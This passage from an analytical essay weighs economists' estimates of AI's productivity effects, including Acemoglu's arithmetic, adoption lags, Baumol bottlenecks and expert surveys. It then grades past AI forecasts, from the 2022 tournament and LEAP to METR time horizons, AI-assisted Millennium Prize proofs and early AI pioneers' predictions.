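| Firms use AI for every exposed task | 19.9% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.28% |
| The same, with twice the saving | 19.9% | 28.8% | 5.7% | 0.56% |
| Half of all tasks | 50% | 30% | 15% | 1.4% |
| Half of all tasks, at half the cost | 50% | 50% | 25% | 2.3% |

(The formula is an approximation for small changes. In the last row, the true gain would be about a third if people kept buying the same mix of goods.)

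To add one percentage point a year to productivity growth for ten years, AI would have to cut costs by roughly 30% on roughly 35% of tasks. That is nearly eight times as many tasks as Acemoglu assumed, and about twice the saving on each. Other economists have made assumptions closer to that. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such estimates, including Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's estimate of between 0.5 and 1.3 percentage points a year. The top of that range is almost twenty times Acemoglu's figure, although both estimates start from judgments about which tasks AI can do.

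### Which of his assumptions have aged

AI's progress since 2024 has cast doubt on three of the four inputs. The 19.9% is based on ratings of whether a language model of GPT-4's generation, or software built on one, could halve the time a task takes. Agents that complete hours of programming on their own could presumably do that for more tasks. The 27% reflects savings by people who used a chatbot as an assistant. An agent that finishes the job could save more, as long as checking its work doesn't take too long. The 23% comes from research on computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for a custom system before it could automate anything. General-purpose models need much less customization.

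Doubling all three would raise Acemoglu's estimate eightfold, to 5.3% over the decade, or about half a percentage point a year. Economists would consider that a major effect, but the leaders of AI companies predict far more.

Acemoglu also counts savings on existing tasks and mostly leaves out new products and scientific discoveries. That omission looks more serious now that AI has solved famous problems in mathematics, though a proof may take decades to affect GDP, if it ever does. His caution about hard tasks has held up better. METR and OpenAI both found AI much weaker at research judgment than at work with checkable answers. Nothing AI has done since 2024 shows that firms will adopt it quickly.

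### Why the gains might take decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan center their argument on adoption. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organizations to change how they work. AI laboratories can speed up invention without doing much to speed up changes in how people work.

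Electricity is the usual example of a technology that raised productivity slowly. Factory owners first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around small motors on individual machines. On this view, a company that gives its staff a chatbot has adopted the new technology but not yet reorganized its work around it.

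Neither author has since moved to a faster timetable. They published a companion guide to the essay in September 2025. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades" and sums up the future of labor as "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same". He also wants governments to promote the spread of AI, so his forecast doesn't reflect a wish for delay. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who led the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, agrees that adoption is important. In Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), he says that how people use AI in their jobs will matter much more to the economy as a whole than who has the best model.

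The comparison with electricity is weak because firms had to buy motors and rebuild factories, whereas AI reaches workers through computers they already own. Agents might also do some of the reorganizing, such as rewriting old software to work with AI. But they can't settle who is liable for a mistake or persuade a department to give up its budget. Narayanan and Kapoor probably disagree with people who expect fast adoption mainly about how much of the delay comes from obstacles that agents can't remove.

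Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, has a related theory about why the gains come late. He calls it the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises. Suppose a firm's 100 employees make 100 units a year. For two years the firm moves eight of them to redesigning its work around AI, and output falls to 92. Statisticians record an 8% fall in productivity, because they count the eight employees' hours but not the value of the new methods those employees are developing. In the third year the eight return to production, and the firm makes 115 units. Measured productivity rises 25% that year, though the firm makes only 15% more than when it started.

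The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports that in February 2026 Brynjolfsson, who co-founded Workhelix, which helps businesses adopt AI, thought the United States was moving from investment into a "harvest phase". He estimated that productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade. He acknowledges that the data are noisy and that confirming a trend takes several quarters.

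So far there is little evidence that the later productivity gains predicted by the J-curve have arrived. Output per hour can rise because each worker has more equipment or because firms work their existing staff and machines harder. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, but a measure of total factor productivity that removes the second effect grew by only 0.07%. Such weak growth is consistent with the J-curve if firms are still in the initial dip, but it's hard to reconcile with the claim that the dip is over. The theory can be tested only if it includes dates for the dip and the later gains, because otherwise it can explain any productivity figure.

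### How growth could feed on itself

Some economists think that arithmetic like Acemoglu's misses what would happen if AI could replace most workers. In a standard textbook model,

*Y* = *A* × *K*^0.4 × *L*^0.6

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *L* is labor, and *A* is the level of technology. Doubling the capital raises output by only about 32%, because there are no extra people to work with it. This is why rich countries can't grow quickly just by building more factories.

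If AI and robots can do people's jobs, owners can manufacture labor as well as capital. Doubling both *K* and *L* doubles output, and owners can reinvest part of the extra output in more of both. Suppose AI workers and robots produce net output each year worth 60% of what they cost to build, and their owners reinvest half of it. The stock of AI workers and robots then grows by 30% a year. If net output is only 20% of the cost, the stock grows by 10% a year.

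AI could also do research, which would raise *A*. Each AI worker would then produce more than one from the previous generation, and the growth rate would rise. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed models of this kind in 2023 and found that automating both production and research could make growth keep accelerating, as Karger and colleagues explain. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly substitute for human labor.

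Even those odds don't make explosive growth likely by 2036. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so he presumably sees less than a 50% chance of it by 2036. If growth becomes explosive in about half the cases where such AI exists, the chance of explosive growth by 2036 is below one in four. This estimate is rough because the two forecasts come from different years and use different definitions of the technology.

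### The work that stays human

Suppose AI can do a share *a* of all the work in the economy and makes that work *x* times as productive. People do the rest no faster than before. If everyone wants the same mix of goods and services, and workers can move to wherever they are needed, total output is multiplied by

1 / (*a*/*x* + 1 − *a*)

As *x* grows without limit, *a*/*x* approaches zero and output approaches 1/(1 − *a*), so an AI that does half of all work instantly and for free would only double output.

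| Share of work AI can do | Output if AI makes that work ten times as productive | Human work as a share of total cost | Output if AI's work is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 91% | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 71% | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 34% | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 9% | 100 times |

The third column illustrates Baumol's effect, named after the economist William Baumol. When some kinds of work become more productive, they get cheaper, and a larger share of spending goes to the kinds that haven't improved. In the second row, human work rises from 20% to 71% of costs, even though people are no less productive at it. Further progress in AI then affects a shrinking share of the economy.

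The Korea Times op-ed *From AI boom to economic bust* (October 2026) uses a simpler version of this argument against the forecasts of AI's leaders. It argues that AI might double productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, but those make up about 20% of the US and British economies, so output would rise by "only 20 percent". That figure is generous, because it assumes that customers want twice as much law and banking at today's prices. If they want the same mix as before, output rises by 11%. Even so, a 20% rise over ten years would be large. It would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, nearly doubling the recent US rate.

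A bottleneck limits how far output can rise, but growth can still be extremely fast until output reaches that limit. The Korea Times reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has predicted US growth of 10% to 15% a year. If AI caused all of that growth and it lasted ten years, output would multiply by 2.6 at the lower rate and by four at the higher one. By the formula, AI would have to do at least 61% of all work in the first case and 75% in the second. Schmidt's 30% a year would require about 93%. The op-ed lists care for children and the elderly, construction, hospitality and personal services as work in which AI will do little for productivity. If it is right about those, AI could not reach 93% by 2036, and reaching even 61% looks very hard without capable robots.

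The formula may be too strict, because people don't insist on a fixed mix of goods and services. If AI made legal advice and entertainment almost free, they would use more of both and perhaps eat out less often, which would weaken the bottleneck. The share *a* is also unlikely to stay fixed, and each new job that AI learns raises the limit. But some small tasks delay a lot of other work. A drug company with a thousand AI-designed compounds still has to wait for clinical trials.

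According to The Korea Times, Elon Musk expects AI to double US growth to more than 4% in 2027, a prediction that will be easier to check.

### What economists expect if AI progresses rapidly

Karger and colleagues, in a study for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, asked separately how capable AI will become and what a given level of capability would do to the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two were from the group the researchers had chosen for prominence. Reweighting for experience and region made little difference to the main results.

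Each respondent gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The scenarios, which LEAP also uses, described what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone had adopted it. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. On average, economists put the chance of slow progress at 38.6%, moderate at 47.4% and rapid at 14%. Respondents then forecast the economy, first taking everything into account and then assuming each scenario in turn had come true. The table gives the economists' medians.

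| | Recent level | 2030, all things considered | 2030, rapid AI progress | 2050, all things considered | 2050, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| TFP growth per year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61.0% | About 59% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
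| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4% | 10.1% | 24.2% | 40.0% | 62.0% |

(The growth rates are averages over the five years up to each date.)

Even if robots and AI outdo people at most work by 2030, the median economist expects growth of only about 3.4% a year over the following decades. At that rate the economy would be 40% larger after ten years, compared with 28% at 2.5% growth. These economists are still much more optimistic than Acemoglu, because in the rapid scenario they expect TFP to grow about one percentage point a year faster than it has recently, roughly fifteen times the effect he calculated.

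They expect people to leave the labor force rather than become unemployed. Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs by 2050 to rapid AI progress, and the rest of the decline to demographics and other trends unrelated to AI. The 6% unemployment rate is well below the 10% to 20% that Amodei has warned of.

The other groups expected somewhat more growth. With rapid AI progress, the median forecast for 2050 was 4% among superforecasters, 4.5% among the public and 5.3% among the AI experts from industry and policy. Economists expected so little growth mainly because new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, and they often mentioned electricity, cars and personal computers. They also cited aging, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

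The economist Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects because they disagree about how good AI will get. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of the economists' growth forecasts for 2030. Each economist's own uncertainty accounted for about 84% of the variance, disagreement about growth in a given AI scenario for 16.1%, and disagreement about which scenario would happen for only 0.3%. By this measure, disagreement about the economic effects of a given level of AI was roughly fifty times as large as disagreement about how good AI will get.

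The 0.3% is less surprising than it looks, because these economists agree that even rapid progress would have a moderate effect on growth. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But if rapid progress adds only about 0.9 points to growth, raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% raises the growth forecast by about 0.1 points. Disagreement about AI would matter much more in a group that included someone who expected rapid progress to bring 15% growth. Cunningham could therefore still be right about the wider dispute between economists and AI companies.

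The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which may have pulled the answers toward the past. The rapid scenario has no upper limit, so it covers both robots that just pass the threshold and the superintelligence that some AI researchers expect by 2030. Two economists who gave different growth forecasts for it may have been imagining different levels of AI capability. Karger and colleagues think this explains little of the disagreement, because the written explanations suggest similar interpretations of the scenario.

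The economists disagreed much more about jobs in 2050. Disagreement within scenarios made up almost 40% of the variance in their forecasts of the share of adults in the labor force. In the rapid scenario, their combined forecasts implied about a one-in-seven chance that the share would fall below 45%, a level with no precedent in modern US data.

### What has shown up so far

By late 2026, AI's clearest effect on the US economy came from spending on data centers, and even that was smaller than many people thought. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the construction boom. It estimates that the boom raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because the US imports most of the equipment. Rising share prices also made households richer and more willing to spend. Together, construction and higher share prices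 raised GDP by an estimated 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Furman stresses that these estimates come from a single model.

Other estimates have varied widely because economists treat imports differently. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* reports that different economists have credited AI investment with 92%, 39% or none of US growth in 2025. Computer equipment, much of it made in Asia, accounts for about three-quarters of a data center's cost. GDP counts only what a country produces, so a $30,000 chip from abroad adds $30,000 as investment and subtracts $30,000 as an import. Economists who don't subtract the import get the large numbers.

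This spending isn't evidence that AI makes anyone more productive, since a boom in building empty offices would also raise GDP for a while. Furman believes AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of his estimate.

Official statistics may also miss part of AI's contribution. Import AI's *AI oversight is difficult* quotes researchers who point out that the price of a given level of AI capability falls almost as fast as the quantity people use rises. If usage grows tenfold while the price falls by 88%, revenue grows by only 20%. Statisticians can adjust for falling prices, but only if their price indexes keep up with improvements in the models.

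About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Reaching a quarter of businesses in the four years since ChatGPT appeared is fast by historical standards. But a firm can count as a user when a few employees draft emails with AI, so the figure shows how widely AI has spread and very little about how much firms have reorganized around it.

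Software development should be among the first fields to show an effect, because programmers adopted AI early and it does their work well. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180%, while software releases rose by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match, so the extra releases may have been of little value to users.

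The bottleneck formula fits those numbers if writing code is about 36% of the work of releasing software. Making that part 2.8 times as productive then raises releases by 30%, and eliminating that work entirely would raise them by only 56%. The real share surely varies between projects, and some of the extra code may have been unnecessary. But the other 64% could plausibly be testing, reviewing and deciding what to build, and AI has so far been weakest at deciding what to build. If agents become good at these tasks too, releases could rise much faster without any further improvement in coding.

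Evidence on jobs is just as mixed. Karger and colleagues cite a finding by Brynjolfsson and two co-authors that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Researchers in Denmark found a similar decline, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, prominent economists surveyed by the Wall Street Journal were almost evenly divided on whether AI was already reducing employment.

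AI companies and their investors are spending as if much larger effects were coming. In *bubbel trubbel*, a conversation published by Krugman (2026), the economist Jared Bernstein said that the industry had invested more than $1 trillion since 2024 and planned to invest about $6 trillion through 2030. He calculated that justifying this investment would take $2 trillion to $3 trillion in revenue, around 2% of world output, compared with a little under $300 billion so far. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics told CBS News, in *Data centers are unpopular*, that $2 trillion by the early 2030s "seems very unlikely".

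Furman, in the same conversation as Bernstein, was less sure that the investors were wrong. He said Bernstein might be right in 80% or 90% of possible futures and the investment would still be worth making, because there is a small chance that one company comes to dominate the whole economy.

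## Which recent forecasts underestimated AI?

Bernstein and Furman disagree about revenue in the 2030s, so we can't yet tell who is right. But many older forecasts about AI can already be checked, either because their dates have passed or because the predicted event happened early. Forecasters mostly underestimated AI's progress on exams, programming and mathematics, and at least one milestone came decades earlier than predicted.

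### The tournament of 2022

The most careful test comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute wanted to know whether people who disagreed could change each other's minds. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, with incentives for both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Participants finalized their forecasts by October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

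By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and four of those concerned tests of AI. Three were about benchmarks: MATH, which consists of competition problems; MMLU, which covers dozens of school, university and professional subjects; and QuALITY, which tests the understanding of long passages. The fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world championship for school pupils, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

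| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four results were independent, the experts' forecasts would have given all four together a chance of about one in 500, and the superforecasters' forecasts about one in 32,000. But all four depended on the same progress in language models, so anyone who underestimated that progress was likely to get every forecast wrong. It is fairer to count the results as one large surprise than as four.

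The participants expected too much of green technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a comparison group of educated members of the public. Yet individual participants failed to beat two baseline forecasts, one that nothing would change and one that the current trend would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but there was only weak evidence that even the median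 beat "no change", and none that it beat the trend. (Accuracy on these questions also showed no clear link to people's views on long-run risks.)

Both groups expected AI benchmark scores to rise but underestimated how much, so predicting that scores would stay at their 2022 level would have been even less accurate.

### A five-year forecast that lasted weeks

LEAP, the institute's newer panel, made a similar mistake. In November and December 2025, its members predicted the best score any AI would achieve on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, as the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged. Because the question is about the best score, the final answer can't be lower than 33%.

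The experts' forecast was badly wrong about the score, but the score is weak evidence of how much AI had improved. A reader commented on the institute's post that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four leading models before it had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems, a fifth of the test. A model that can solve a fifth of such problems would, by luck, solve five or more out of 15 about one time in six.

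A quarter of the superforecasters on the panel expected at least 60% by 2030, and they may still be right.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In August and September 2025, LEAP's median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). Experts with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians might be a year or a year and a half from solving one. Those with low forecasts often argued that the problems needed new concepts, which current AI couldn't invent. One of them cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each solution. He had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious.

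On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations for fluid flow can break down, with a quantity such as pressure growing to infinity. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it cracked one of math's grand challenges* that 10,000 agents were working on the problem at one point. Hassabis's timing was close, though his year and a half had ended about two months earlier and a rival company announced a solution first.

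A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, followed on November 20. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Hindustan Times reported that two independent groups confirmed the next day that the proof is correct.

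Hardly anyone expected this in 2026. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters had put the chance of another Millennium Prize problem being solved by the end of the year at 10%. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

It is harder to say whether the proof settles LEAP's question of whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the problems by each date. Under the criteria that Murphy and colleagues published, the Clay Institute must credibly report either that AI found a solution, or that people found one and testify to substantial help from AI. In the second case, a majority of five specialists must also agree that AI's part was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have produced it without AI. Without a credible report, the answer is no, even if a computer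 has checked the proof.

These criteria don't mention the prize, so a clear statement from the Clay Institute might be enough. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP paper, read them more strictly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he took "solved" to mean that the solution meets the Clay Institute's conditions for a prize. A recognized outlet must publish the solution, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians around the world must accept it. On that reading, no proof from 2026 can count before late 2028, so the answer for 2027 is already no. Mayland gave probabilities of 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

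The Clay Institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the Riemann proof "an announcement of historic significance", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But he also said the institute had not decided about the prize, whose rules date from "a pre-AI era", as The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports. HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行* reports that the institute has moved the Riemann hypothesis from its list of unsolved problems to a list of active ones, though this Japanese summary also credits the proof to the wrong mathematician.

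Hours after Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician revealed that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. If it holds up, the five specialists might doubt that proving the hypothesis required AI. The Navier–Stokes problem might not raise that doubt, provided the Clay Institute accepts that OpenAI's system found the solution itself.

The panel's 60% forecast for 2040 was on the right side of 50%, and it would be unfair to call it a miss just because the event came early. The shorter forecasts are better evidence of whether the panel underestimated AI. If the 10% for 2027 is spread evenly over the period, it implies a chance of only about 5% by November 2026.

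The panel's median of 10% for 2027 suggests that most of the experts were forecasting the mathematics itself, and they were much too cautious about it. Some did mention the two-year wait, which could have lowered their numbers. But if most had been thinking of that rule, the median would have been close to zero, like Mayland's forecast.

Users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem in isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020). Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median date of December 2035 for an AI that works independently and gets its proof into a peer-reviewed journal. Only 17 people had answered it, and the journal requirement could still delay a qualifying proof by years.

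### Software tasks in 2026

LEAP's forecasts of time horizons went wrong even faster. In April and May 2026, all three groups gave median forecasts of 3 to 3.5 hours for the longest end-of-2026 time horizon at 80% success, although METR had already measured one of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

METR's November update reportedly found that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, takes that figure and a doubling time of 3.6 months from the news site The Information, but doesn't give a success rate. If the models finish 40-hour tasks 50% of the time, and the tasks they finish 80% of the time are still about five times shorter, the figure comparable to the panel's forecast would be eight hours. That would be more than twice what the panel expected for the end of 2026, and the median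 expert gave AI even odds of reaching that level by 2030.

The conversion is rough, and METR has also changed its tasks. Still, extending METR's January trend from 3 hours and 6 minutes would have given a forecast of about 11 hours for December, much closer than the panel's.

People who study AI progress for a living made the same kind of error. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of it being below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of it being above about 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to slightly less than 20 by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. On March 5, Cotra wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks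 longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. Her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours, if METR could still measure horizons that long.

Cotra's January forecast was probably too low, and her March correction may have gone slightly too far, because the newest models probably fall between the two. METR had earlier put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at only about 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, but GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours if the work-week figure is for a 50% success rate. Claude Fable 5.2 scored five points higher than Astra on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which would mean one more doubling, to about 80 hours, by the rule of thumb that Naam mentions.

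Cotra also doubts the measure will mean much for tasks that long, because a project that takes months is usually a collection of shorter jobs and is easier to divide among several people than a one-hour bug fix. If agents can reliably do 80-hour jobs, teams of them might manage far longer projects, although she thinks splitting up the work would itself take a lot of skill.

According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR estimated a factor of about two for Anthropic. This is a weaker example because the low end of METR's range would still fit Greenblatt's forecast.

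### What AI researchers expected

Katja Grace and colleagues have surveyed AI researchers repeatedly since 2016. In the first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), 352 researchers estimated when AI would be able to do various tasks. Several arrived well before the median forecast:

- **Simple programs.** The researchers expected AI to write good Python code for basic algorithms, such as sorting a list, by about 2024. OpenAI's Codex could do that in 2021.
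- **School essays.** They expected AI to write an essay that would get a high grade in high school by 2026. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were doing this by 2023.
- **The Putnam competition.** They thought AI would match the best entrants in this contest for North American undergraduates around 2050. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, while the best human score was 90.
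- **Research mathematics.** They expected AI to prove theorems for the top journals, routinely and without help, around 2060. That looks likely to come about three decades early, if it hasn't come already.

The researchers were too optimistic about laundry. They expected a robot to fold it as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but none could.

The surveys also show how quickly opinion can change. In 2022, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. When Grace and colleagues asked again in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the date was 2047. A forecast that moves 13 years in one year was never very reliable. The wording of the question made an even larger difference. In the same 2023 survey, researchers gave 2116 as the date by which there was a 50% chance that every *occupation* would be fully automated. The dates for single tasks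 are better evidence, because people can check them.

### A five-year scenario

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. It is a good test of a five-year forecast, although it contains few probabilities and much of the grading depends on judgment.

| Prediction | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
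| 2022: companies turn large language models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 | Hit |
| 2023: training costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and investors rush into start-ups whose products mostly don't work yet | GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and investment surged | Hit |
| 2024: the largest training run takes about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | About right for 2024, but companies used roughly ten times as much the next year | Hit, then too low |
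| 2024: excitement about AI begins to fade | Spending and use kept growing | Too low |
| 2024: the United States and China fight over chips, with export controls | The United States imposed broad controls in October 2022 | Hit, but earlier |
| 2025: AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Meta's Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022 | Too low |
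| By 2026: AI propaganda and censorship help split the internet into separate political territories | Nothing so drastic happened | Too high |
| 2026: useful AI assistants arrive, built on methods from game-playing AI | Agents do hours of programming, but they came mainly from language models trained on mathematics and code | Hit, by another route |

Kokotajlo got the general course of events right at a time when few people outside the field had heard of language models. His errors about AI's capabilities were mostly underestimates. His milestones were mainly about games and conversation, and he didn't foresee that AI would advance most dramatically in mathematics.

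One accurate scenario doesn't show that its author has a reliable method. Other people wrote about AI's future in 2021, and readers remember this piece partly because it proved accurate. On several measures, progress has been slower than his later scenario, AI 2027, predicted.

### Are these misses typical?

A forecasting tournament on Metaculus, commissioned in 2019 by the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, provides contrary evidence. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examines where each result fell within the distribution that forecasters had predicted. If the forecasts were unbiased, about a tenth of the results should fall in each tenth of that distribution.

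Prieto found no sign of overall bias across the 69 questions. The forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks, but too much growth in computing power and the number of AI papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, though that may have been chance. An earlier set of 34 questions showed no bias either.

This might mean that AI improves quickly on tests while its effects lag behind. Prieto is wary of that conclusion because some of the other measures had little to do with AI's progress. One measured the computing power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the questions were also settled before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

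Big misses attract attention, which is another reason for caution. Suppose a perfectly calibrated panel makes 100 forecasts. About ten results will still be higher than the panel's 90th percentile, and a newsletter that covered only those ten would make the panel look badly calibrated. Prieto and the XPT's organizers avoided this problem by grading every question that had an answer. Both still found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores, so selective reporting can't explain that result.

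Selection is a more serious problem for LEAP. A single high score showed that the experts' forecast of 33% by 2030 was too low. If they had forecast 90%, nobody could have shown that it was too high until the end of 2030. LEAP began in June 2025, so the errors found so far are almost certainly underestimates, and its overestimates will mostly appear later.

Nearly all the underestimates involve tasks with answers that a computer or an expert can check, such as exam questions, programs and proofs. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, which probably explains much of the pattern. But the pattern could also come partly from the choice of questions, because forecasters prefer to ask about tasks with clear answers that can be graded.

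In Prieto's results, forecasters overestimated computing power and the number of papers, which are also easy to check but aren't tasks for an AI. So a preference for questions with clear answers doesn't by itself produce underestimates, and the training of the models is the better of the two explanations.

AI has done less well at ordinary office work. Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's jobs, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The two models in the title have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Few forecasters had made numerical, dated predictions about this kind of work, so the result can't show whether they would have expected too much or too little.

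## Which forecasts overestimated AI?

Since the 1950s, many forecasters have predicted dates by which computers would think like people, drive cars or take over whole professions, and most of those dates were too early.

### The founders of the field

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped to found AI, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), a review of old AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, dates the remark to 1960, although writers often date it to 1965, when it appeared in a book. The 1960 date makes the deadline 1980, which Simon missed by decades. He also predicted that people would keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as manual work in rough surroundings and face-to-face services. Robots still can't do much of this work well in 2026, so Simon predicted fairly well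 which jobs would take longest to automate.

Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. It took 40 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The mathematician I.J. Good guessed in 1962 that by 1978 machines would be designing better machines and setting off an explosion in science. By 1970 he had moved his date back 16 years, expecting a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years.

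Muehlhauser concludes that optimism in the field peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers commonly exaggerate it. Most early papers gave no timetable, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to publish one. In the earliest survey he found, from 1972, 27% of 67 British and American computer scientists expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. So about 58% expected it by 2022, which was too soon, but only about a quarter had a timetable as short as Simon's.

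In 1970, Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. This failed forecast is famous, but Minsky may never have made it. He denied saying it, and the article was careless elsewhere, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

Muehlhauser found only one cycle in which researchers promised human-level AI and failed to deliver, although people often cite this period as the first of several. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems, and few researchers at the time promised much more. One wave of failed predictions is weak grounds for discounting today's predictions.

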